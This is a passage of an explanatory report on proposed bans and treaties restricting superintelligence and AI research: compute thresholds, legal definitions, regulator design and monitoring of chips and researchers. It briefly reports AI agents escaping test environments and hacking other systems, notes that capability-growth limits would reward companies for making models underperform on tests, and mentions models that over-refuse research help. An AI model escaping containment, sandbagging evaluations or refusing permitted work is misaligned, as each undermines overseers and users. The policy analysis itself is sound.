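Work designed to materially improve one of these skills automatically counts as facilitating superintelligence. Suppose a start-up trains an AI to run an online shop, set prices, collect payments and pay suppliers without supervision. The draft's financial skill includes the ability to "obtain, control or direct financial assets, credit, or revenue-generating activity" on a scale that can buy services or equipment. On a literal reading, the start-up commits an offence if it makes the AI noticeably better at running the shop. The same applies to a security firm that trains an AI to test its clients' defences, because the AI needs to be able to break through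 them.

Regulations might narrow this, and the draft requires ministers to explain why their rules restrict no more than necessary. But as written, the draft could make many ordinary efforts to improve existing models criminal while letting those models stay on sale. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would normally have to order the destruction of the models involved. Defendants charged with intentional development could not rely on the defence that they meant to produce benefits, or that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". The draft has no scientific exemption like the one in the rules on geoengineering.

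### By the use of AI to build AI

ControlAI's draft separately bans automated AI research, with the same maximum penalties. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect it to come from AI that improves AI. Scher and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which automated research produces substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. A ban on automated research would take effect before anyone knew what the research would produce.

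The draft forbids work aimed at enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research to a substantial extent. This research could include choosing hypotheses, designing training methods, generating data, running experiments or designing specialised chips. An AI acts with material autonomy if it determines or influences the goals, designs or methods of the work without a person having specified or approved them before each material stage.

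Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to find a better way to train a model, and overnight it invents and tests 200 methods. If nobody approved the methods beforehand, the project probably falls within the ban. It would be lawful if the engineer had come up with the methods and the agent had only tested them. It might also be lawful if the agent had proposed the methods and the engineer had approved them without reading them, because for automated research the draft requires only approval by a natural person. For precursor skills, by contrast, it disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory".

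Another gap in the wording is that it targets the objective of "enabling" AI to do research, so a company using a model that can already do research could argue that it isn't enabling anything. A court might well reject that argument, since the ban is meant to prevent the feedback loop. The ban covers research rather than a product, and it would affect the leading companies immediately. Some technology companies claimed in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code, and AI has taken on more of their research since then.

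The American bill addresses the same problem by banning a type of finished system, AI that can modify its own functions. That description might cover an AI that adjusted its own settings but not one that designed a completely separate successor.

### By the amount of computing

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, would have the United States and China lead an international halt. Its first article bans superintelligence. The rest mostly restricts things that officials can measure or classify in advance, starting with the computing used in training.

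A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. For language models, engineers commonly estimate the total as

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights in use × number of tokens of training text,

where a token is a word or part of one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, uses about 37 billion weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the figure of 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give. The draft agreement sets these limits:

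| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the code, data and expected computing in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, unless the agreement's technical body grants an exception |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

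Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Their proposal therefore limits computing instead of defining which models are dangerous. Like the 14-day limit on embryo research, a computing limit is attractive because people can count the amount and agree on the answer. Arms treaties have used similar limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, without having to define which warheads were too dangerous.

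The smaller limit is meant to avoid affecting hobbyists and most small laboratories. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at half their top speed. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years.

Nearly every leading model was trained with more computation than the limit allows. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. The agreement would forbid new training runs over the limit but not existing models, so people could continue to use the leading models of late 2026. Their makers could not train larger successors, and a separate limit on further training would prevent them from heavily retraining the existing models.

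Training compute can overstate or understate how close a model is to superintelligence. A large model that only predicts the weather could exceed 10^24 FLOP without being any closer, so the draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The limit counts only training, so a model could become more capable without exceeding it if users let the model work longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such progress could weaken their plan.

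Better methods also weaken a limit on computing. The draft relies on an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would match one of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP from August 2025, roughly the size of DeepSeek-R1. In a little over four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve what one of 10^24 FLOP does today, and anyone with 16 chips could complete it in a week without telling the inspectors.

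Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), already before Congress, is a cruder limit on computing. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. It would not ban research or models. Developers could keep training in existing data centres, and better methods would let them do more with the same chips.

### By a discovery's effect on the field

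Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research because a limit on computing would stop working if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make the halt last. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Besides steady progress, a similar leap could come with little warning, and a different approach to AI might hardly need specialised chips.

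The article covers research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. It lists four categories:

1. Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required".
2. Methods for training across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or for evading the computing limits.
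3. Advances in making AI chips or their components.
4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Only the category on training methods deals directly with more capable AI. The other three protect inspectors' ability to enforce the limits. A chip that used half the electricity would be harmless in itself, but it would make an illegal data centre easier to hide. The restrictions on manufacturing could also affect people with no interest in superintelligence, because phone chips are made with some of the same processes.

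Whether Article VIII covers a piece of research depends mainly on its risk. It would cover a student's discovery of a much cheaper way to train language models, whatever the student's purpose. Asilomar's list of deferred experiments was also based on risk, but it named features that any researcher in the lab could check. Applying Article VIII's terms "significantly" and "dramatically" requires a forecast of how much a new method will improve models before anyone has used it to train one.

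The draft exempts research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, provided it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The condition matters because "scientific discovery" is one of the permitted uses, and an AI that could make discoveries in every science would be close to what the agreement is meant to prevent. Benson-Tilsen had noticed the same difficulty, that the makers of a general AI scientist could claim it was only a tool for thinking. Officials would have trouble judging such projects under any of these bans.

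Under the MIRI draft, a research division with representatives from every member country would sort the restricted work into two groups. Researchers could continue "controlled" work as long as their governments monitored it and made it available for review. They would have to stop "prohibited" work, and governments could not fund, teach or publish it, or help anyone do it abroad. The American pathogen policy also separates forbidden from reviewable research, but it at least ties the boundary to how likely a dangerous outcome is, while the MIRI draft lets the research division decide.

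In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could also move the boundary for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. Moving it quickly would help if somebody made an unexpected discovery, but would be hard to reconcile with the American rule against vague criminal laws. A country could deal with this by making it a crime to disobey an official's written order to stop, instead of criminalizing the whole category of research from the start.

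For training runs that need approval, the draft would allow developers to use only techniques on a permitted list. A new technique would be forbidden until the technical body added it. The British embryo law of 2008 works the same way.

Article VIII bans research but leaves existing products almost untouched. Many of the people who made the models of late 2026 would have to find other work, though people could keep using the models themselves.

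### The European exception for research

Unlike a ban on research, the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mainly regulates systems and models once a company offers them to others or puts them into service. It exempts research, testing and development "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", as well as models developed and used solely for scientific research. A company that trained a superintelligence only to study it would therefore be largely outside the Act.

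The Act sets a computing threshold that developers may lawfully cross, but crossing it triggers extra duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit, poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model before release.

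Recent escapes by AI agents from test environments have led to a dispute over the research exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had escaped and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, and some lawyers argued that the exemption meant the law did not cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month, according to Reuters.

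The lawyers have a reasonable argument if the company had not yet released the model, since a safety exercise before release is testing in the ordinary sense. The Act's exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and this exclusion could apply because Hugging Face is a real company. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The companies can answer that they intended a laboratory test and that the agents escaped by accident.

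The exemption is weaker if the agents ran on a model already on the market. A provider must reduce the risks of a released model even if it calls one use of the model a test. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Hacking is also a crime in every EU country, whether or not the AI Act applies.

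European legislators chose to control AI models at release for much the same reason that arms negotiators chose to control weapons at the field test. They assumed that a model does little harm before anybody sells it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face are evidence against that assumption.

### Where the bills stand

None of the American proposals had become law by early December 2026. Apart from the Sanders-Casar bill and the data centre moratorium, the main ones are the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that each of these three acts would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

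| Proposal | What it would restrict | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently, advanced development temporarily | Sponsors unveiled it on 23 September 2026, still without a bill number |
| Data centre moratorium | Construction of new data centres | Introduced in March 2026 and sent to a Senate committee |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Proposed in revised form |
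| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Release of advanced models without approval | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models, and possibly the speed of progress | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| British superintelligence bill | Superintelligence, its precursors and automated AI research | Introduced on 8 September 2026, with a second reading scheduled for 13 November |

The Sanders-Casar bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump opposes international control of AI and told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported. He also said he would call all AI "superintelligence", which won't help people trying to ban superintelligence specifically. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants action on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged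 that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban and seek a treaty during the country's G20 presidency in 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government said the bill was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Figueiredo (2026) adds in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

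According to the Transformer article, the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. None of the other proposals includes this idea. Such limits would not ban a line of research or a product, but they would need an agreed way to measure capability. Suppose the regulator let a model's score on some test rise by at most 10 points a year. Going from 20 to 30 would remove an eighth of the model's errors, while going from 85 to 95 would remove two thirds. The same rule would permit very different amounts of progress, and companies would have a reason to make their models do badly on the test.

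A limit on growth would also have to cover unreleased models, or a developer could advance quickly in private and release the results slowly. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which might let officials see those models. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If methods kept improving at the rate in the MIRI draft, developers could by then train a model as capable as today's with about a fifth of the computing.

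## How would a regulator judge AI research close to the line?

A regulator could not settle most borderline cases from a definition alone. The definitions proposed so far lead to different rulings on the same project, and some depend on forecasts that experts find hard to make. How a regulator reaches a ruling, and how quickly, would therefore matter about as much as the definition's wording.

### Five invented projects

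These projects are invented, with details chosen to show where the definitions differ:

- Cheaper training code: An engineer at a company that openly hopes to build superintelligence writes code that cuts the computing needed to train a language model by 30%. The engineer only wants to lower the company's bills.
- Drug model: A drug company uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that predicts which molecules will stick to a protein. Its designers don't know that the same design would also improve general-purpose models.
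- Safety study: Researchers look inside a language model for signs that it is about to give a false answer. By chance they discover a way to train such models with a quarter of the computing.
- Research agent: A firm that makes translation software lets an AI agent rewrite its training code. The agent chooses the changes, tests them in 1,000 small training runs of 10^20 FLOP each, and keeps whatever works.
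- Theory paper: A mathematician proves that a new kind of network could in principle learn from far less text. The mathematician does no experiments, but writes in the introduction that the goal is a machine more capable than people.

The table uses simplified versions of the definitions in the proposed bans. These classify research by aim (work meant to create AI more capable than people), capability (systems that match people across a broad range of tasks), effect (research that materially advances the field towards superintelligence), process (AI doing AI research without a person approving each stage) and input (training runs above 10^24 FLOP). "Caught" means that the definition covers the project, even if officials might only monitor it.

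| Project | Aim | Capability | Effect | Process | Input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper training code | Unclear | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Missed |
| Drug model | Missed | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Caught |
| Safety study | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Research agent | Missed | Unclear | Unclear | Caught | Missed |
| Theory paper | Caught | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Missed |

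No two definitions clearly cover the same project. The definition by aim clearly covers only the theory paper, because its author stated the aim openly. For the cheaper code, a court would have to decide whether the engineer's aim or the employer's counts. A definition by aim tends to miss people who are careless or who keep their aims to themselves.

The definition by capability doesn't clearly cover any of the projects, because four of them produce no general-purpose system. The research agent is a doubtful case because the model behind it might already be one that, in Sanders and Casar's words, "can easily be modified" to match people. A regulator using this definition, or any other test based on results, is most likely to err by acting too late. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes this objection to proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead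 to human extinction. It recommends clear thresholds well short of the disaster, with strict liability, so that a company would be liable for crossing one whatever it intended. That would end the argument over whose aim counts, but it would be fair to the drug model's designers only if they could check the threshold for themselves.

The definition by effect covers the safety study once the researchers know their result, but leaves everything else in doubt. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts training methods that "dramatically reduce" the computing required. They assume a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a 30% saving equals about four months of progress, which is hardly dramatic, but three such savings would equal almost a year if they multiplied fully. A regulator who judged each project separately could therefore allow every step of an advance that the agreement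 was meant to prevent.

Another version of the same article leaves out the vague word "dramatically", which makes the rule clearer by making it much broader. *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, restricts any advance in the methods behind leading models that "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". The cheaper code would be restricted, but so would a training method whose only benefit was a chatbot that used less electricity.

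The definition by process depends on how people do the work rather than how dangerous the result is. It therefore covers the translation firm's research agent, even though the firm is unlikely to produce superintelligence, but would miss an engineer who thought of the same changes unaided. Much could depend on where governments drew this line. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that the United States give China equal access to the world's computer chip supply if China bans recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The two governments would first have to agree on whether the ban covers the translation firm's tests.

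The definition by input covers the drug model, unless officials grant it one of the MIRI draft's exceptions for medical technology. The model's compute figure is invented but realistic, since the American company EvolutionaryScale reported using about 10^24 FLOP for a protein model in 2024. The definition misses the research agent because the limit applies to each training run separately, even though the 1,000 tests together use 10^23 FLOP, ten times the level at which the draft would require approval for a single run.

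Defining research by its inputs also tends to miss good ideas that need little computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide.

### Borrowing the wording of the pathogen policy

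An AI law could borrow the three-part wording of the U.S. Government policy on pathogens, but it would need its own list of outcomes. Suppose it forbade research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these:

- a general-purpose AI system more capable than any now in use
- a cut of at least half in the computing needed to train a general-purpose system
- an AI system that improves training methods without human direction

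| Project | Seeks it? | Achieves it? | Substantial risk? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper training code | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Drug model | No | Not yet | Unclear | Unclear |
| Safety study | No | Yes | No | Forbidden once the result appears |
| Research agent | Yes | Yes, if it works | Yes | Forbidden |
| Theory paper | Yes | No | Unclear | Forbidden |

The combined wording covers three of the five projects, more than any single definition in the earlier table, but it also combines the errors of those definitions. The mathematician breaks the law because of a candid statement, and the safety researchers break it because of a lucky result. Whether the law covers the cheaper code and the drug model still depends on somebody's forecast.

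Parts of the pathogen policy don't transfer well to AI. Its condition about serious harm to society is meant to keep most microbiology out of the ban, but in AI it could exempt almost all research or almost none. A single 30% saving will not cause a catastrophe, but supporters of a ban believe that a long series of such savings could.

The duty to stop at once after an accidental result would also achieve less in AI research than in microbiology. A microbiologist can leave the dangerous strain in a freezer or destroy it. The safety researchers' discovery may fit in one sentence that they cannot forget and any colleague could use, so stopping would do little unless they also kept the result secret.

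An exemption like the policy's for computational work would leave the theory paper alone until somebody proposed to train a network based on it. That seems sensible for pure mathematics. In most AI research, however, the design and the product are both software, and the only later step that resembles building an organism is a large training run.

### Can anyone tell in advance which research matters?

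A regulator could easily have overlooked the transformer. Eight researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 as a better way to translate text. Their largest model trained for three and a half days on eight chips and used about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the level at which the MIRI draft would require a report. Definitions by aim, capability, process or input would all have missed it. The researchers wrote that they planned to try the design on images, audio and video, which would have given an alert regulator some warning that it had uses beyond translation. But better translations were weak evidence that nearly all leading AI systems would soon depend on it.

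Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a reason why such discoveries are hard to recognise. They trained small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, the older type of network that the transformer replaced. They expressed the advantage of a new method as a factor f(C), defined so that

the new method with computing C ÷ f(C) performs as well as the old method with computing C.

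If f(C) is the same for every C, a small experiment shows the method's full value. This seemed true of most of the improvements they tested, and most of those cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computing, from a factor of about 8 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a better one. They extended the trend and estimated a factor of about 77 for the computing budgets of 2017 and, even for an early version of the transformer, 352 for those of 2023.

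A regulator who tested the transformer in a small experiment would therefore have seen a useful improvement but missed most of its value. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small tests and better in large ones. Their own largest transformer had only 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than leading models have, and they accept that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Other estimates differ widely. The MIRI draft uses a factor of 7.2, and another study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found 20 to 50. Since experts still disagree this much about the field's most important discovery years afterwards, a regulator can't expect precise forecasts about new ones.

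Small experiments can also make a method look better than it is. Scher reports that people in the industry say many ideas that do well in small tests work poorly at larger scale. Banning every idea with a promising early result would forbid a lot of research that would never have mattered.

Even the size of an improvement depends on the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that run only part of the network at a time. Their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A law against halving the computing needed for training would have to name the older method to use as a baseline, because otherwise a company would choose the newest one and a prosecutor would choose an old one.

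These findings are also partly good news for regulators. If the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only in large training runs, a limit on computing makes those methods harder to discover as well as to use. The limit would be most useful against the methods that a regulator is likely to misjudge from small tests. It would not help against a method that saved a lot of computing at every scale.

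### When safety research makes AI more capable

Safety and capability research overlap because an AI system that does what people want is both safer and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a well-documented example. People compare pairs of an AI system's outputs, and further training makes the system produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including members of their safety teams, published a version of the method in 2017. They wanted a way to convey goals that nobody could write down as a formula.

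In 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, used the same method and started the commercial boom in AI.

Gundlach and colleagues mention a related technique, constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles. They list it among methods that make models more useful without making the main stage of training more efficient. A regulator that measured progress only by the computing saved would miss such methods, but one that measured usefulness might have banned them, along with one of the main ways to get models to refuse harmful requests.

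Some researchers think that safety can be separated from capability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) treats safety research as a category of its own, which includes analysing how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and finding ways to measure the properties of AI systems that make such a catastrophe more likely. Because this defines the field by its subject, research that fits the definition could still help somebody build a stronger model.

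In 2024 Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, proposed a stricter standard, that safety research should pursue goals that general progress would not achieve anyway. They had compared the scores of dozens of models on tests of safety and of general ability, and found that many of the safety scores rose with general ability. A regulator could use this standard to choose which projects to allow, though it would be less useful for handling what those projects discover. The invented safety study would probably pass, because spotting false answers is a different goal from training models cheaply, but the researchers would still have to deal with their accidental discovery. The MIRI draft would have each country set up a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries, so the researchers could publish the part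 about false answers and hand over the rest.

A regulator who stopped too much safety research could also make a temporary ban permanent. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their halt only after years of success in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Such progress may require experiments on fairly capable models. Their draft lets officials make exceptions for safety evaluations, but the exceptions would have to be broad enough for alignment research to succeed.

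### Who decides, and how?

| Method | Main strength | Main risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed list of forbidden work | Researchers can check it themselves | It misses new methods and points people to promising ones |
| Expert body that can redraw the line | It can respond to discoveries | Capture by interested parties, expanding scope |
| Advance rulings | Researchers know where they stand before they start | Delay, leaks |
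| List of permitted work | New methods are forbidden by default | Delay, an advantage for established companies |
| Expiry dates | Officials have to justify a restriction again | Routine renewal, or a lapse because of deadlock |

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests a fixed list of specific lines of algorithmic research that officials consider too dangerous. This is the easiest method to reconcile with the American rule against vague criminal laws. But nobody in 2016 could have listed the transformer, which was introduced in 2017, and the American government moved from listing pathogens to judging risk. A public list of dangerous AI ideas would also show ambitious researchers abroad what to try.

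The MIRI draft relies on an expert body, its Research Controls division. Researchers, companies and governments could ask the division whether a project was restricted, or ask it to change the definition. The United States and China could each veto its decisions. The veto would stop either country from using the division against the other, but would also let either protect its own companies from a justified restriction.

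Industry could influence such a body too, because the people best able to judge AI research mostly work for AI companies or used to. The American review body for pathogens must confirm that its members have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year on its recommendations. An AI body could copy these rules, but it might struggle to find enough experts if it excluded everyone with company shares or a recent job in the industry.

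An expert body's scope can also grow. Scher and colleagues want to be able to add other approaches to AI if they begin to look dangerous, such as connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain. That would bring neuroscientists under an agreement about computers. The American halt on pathogen research is a warning against too broad a scope. Reason (2025), an American magazine, reports that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the 40 suspensions, because some of the projects posed minimal risk to the public.

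Advance rulings would let researchers find out whether a project is allowed before they begin. Scher proposes that organisations doing work close to the line register their research plans for review. He expects this mainly to prevent accidental violations. It would also make deliberate violations harder to excuse, since anyone caught doing forbidden work would have either received a mistaken approval or avoided the review. He acknowledges that the effects of research are hard to predict and that existing reviews, such as those for clinical trials, are slow.

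Fast review matters more in AI than in medicine. Reviewing a pathogen project may take 90 days. At the threefold annual rate, the computing needed for a given level of AI capability falls by about a quarter in that time. Requests could also overwhelm the regulator, since the hypothetical research agent alone tests 1,000 changes. Scher therefore suggests automating much of the review. A regulator would still need a rule for late answers. Counting silence as approval would let dangerous work through when the office was overloaded, while counting it as refusal would ban any project the office didn't review in time. The office would also hold descriptions of the field's most powerful unpublished ideas, which would make it a target for spies.

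With a list of permitted work, officials don't have to predict which new methods will be dangerous. Under the MIRI draft, they would also approve in advance a set of small changes to each training run, so that engineers could adjust it without asking again. But the draft's list applies to training rather than research. The engineer with the more efficient code could still write it and test it in small runs, and would need approval only to use it in a larger one. Companies whose methods were already on the list would have little reason to help a rival add a better one.

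*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also proposes that developers' model specifications prohibit models from accelerating AI research. A model can refuse in seconds, but it would have to classify the same borderline projects without a hearing or an appeal, and a cautious setting could block students' homework.

Expiry dates can partly prevent a ban's scope from expanding. The MIRI draft's 30-day limit on emergency changes stops one official from widening the ban permanently, though a country could also let a necessary change lapse to help its own laboratories. The American pathogen policy has no expiry date, but the White House must review it at least every four years. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee that anyone reconsiders the question. Since 2015, Congress has blocked trials of gene-edited embryos through spending laws that must be renewed each year.

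A regulator could combine these methods, keeping criminal penalties for a short list of forbidden work and judging the rest through rulings that expire after a year or two. The list could include autonomous research agents, with an exemption for small firms such as the translation company. The engineer with the cheaper code could ask for a ruling, the safety researchers could report their discovery in confidence, and the mathematician could publish. The regulator would probably still miss the drug model, because its designers would have no reason to ask for a ruling.

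## How could compliance with an AI research ban be monitored?

Inspectors could probably detect a very large AI training run, but they would struggle to detect the small experiments that come before it. Most monitoring proposals therefore involve both tracking AI chips and watching the people and organisations able to do the research. Watching people is becoming less useful because AI systems now do much of the research.

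### What does AI research leave visible?

An AI research project uses chips, electricity and paid staff, and it produces code, experiment logs and usually papers. Payments can show that a company rented computers, but not what it did with them. Code is the best evidence of what researchers are doing, but inspectors need access to it. Papers would largely disappear, since people who break a ban have a reason not to publish. Scher still thinks governments should read what is published, because some researchers might defy a ban openly out of conviction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared work.

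Chips are the easiest of these to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips. Each H100 chip uses roughly as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them needs as much as a sizeable town.

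But counting chips doesn't show whether methods are improving. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a Llama model from Meta that took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but even if the true number were several times higher, DeepSeek-V3 would still have needed far fewer chip-hours.

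### How much computing does a new method need?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computation was used to develop 36 methods that later went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their direct predecessors. Barnett chose these models because they were among the best open models at their release and their developers had described the training in detail. For each method, Barnett added up the computation used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison, and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

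The total computation a experiment uses and the speed of the hardware it needs can differ widely. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on chips that together had less than a tenth the speed of one H100. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s, because its inventors had to test it on a large cluster. A quarter of the methods used negligible computation. Many of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers didn't need to train a whole model to check the result.

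A cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the 36 methods. A cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would also have ruled out only about half. Barnett concludes that limits on computing are unlikely to slow the improvement of methods dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures.

The published experiments leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing at larger scale, so the true amounts of computing power used were higher. But these researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to limit their use, so they might manage with less under a ban.

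Barnett also found that the computing used in such experiments grew by about 2.5 times a year, and the hardware by about 2.1 times. If this growth continued, a typical new method in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding. But laboratories were also buying more chips in those years, so the trend may reflect what researchers had rather than what they needed.

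Inspectors would get a second chance to detect banned research when researchers tried to confirm an idea. Small experiments are a poor guide to large ones, so a secret team that found a promising method with a few chips could not be sure it would improve a leading model without a much larger run. Other countries would have some hope of detecting that run, as they do with field tests of weapons under an arms treaty.

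### Which clusters could inspectors find?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. At half their top speed, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level it forbids.

The limit would therefore make a forbidden training run very slow on an undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size, but it would hardly affect experiments. About half of the methods in Barnett's sample took less than roughly 10^21 FLOP to develop, which 16 H100s can perform in under 18 hours.

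Larger secret clusters are more dangerous but easier to find. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgments about detection with training times for each cluster size. The training times assume the same speed per chip, ignoring the efficiency that large clusters lose in communication between chips.

| H100s in the cluster | Could governments find it? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
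| 16 | Probably hard | 2 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably, with intelligence agencies | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Yes, from its size and power use | 3 hours |

The most worrying clusters have a hundred to a few thousand chips, because they could complete a forbidden training run within months and might escape notice. Scher and colleagues propose looking for them through sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with data centre technicians and police investigations of smuggling. Each government would search its own territory while foreign inspectors watched, which works poorly if the government itself is hiding the chips.

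The limit of 16 chips would also have to shrink if methods kept improving. At the threefold annual rate the draft assumes, the equivalent limit would be about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers to keep the same level of control. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong, which is partly why they want to restrict research.

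### How many people would governments have to watch?

Estimates of how many people can advance the leading models depend on whom they include:

| Group | Approximate number |
| --- | --- |
| People critical to developing leading models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
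| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Up to tens of millions |

Scher and colleagues reached the second figure by adding up the contributors named in the reports on six model families, 2,708 in all, and allowing for companies that publish no such list. The figure of hundreds is less certain because it rests partly on an interview in which the head of an Amazon AI laboratory guessed that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a giant computing budget.

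In a later paper, Scher considers tens of thousands of people a reasonable overall estimate. A government could keep in touch with that many, but the smaller counts include only people who have already done this work, and many others could learn it. In the 2025 talk, Scher called the small number of top researchers a reason for optimism but acknowledged that verifying the research ban was one of the plan's weak points.

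### The 28 mechanisms

Scher's June 2026 catalogue lists 28 mechanisms for gaining confidence that countries are obeying restrictions on AI research. The list doesn't depend on exactly which research the restrictions forbid. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a government with a secret programme, an established AI company, and academics or other researchers with few resources. The catalogue groups the mechanisms into four categories by target.

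| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
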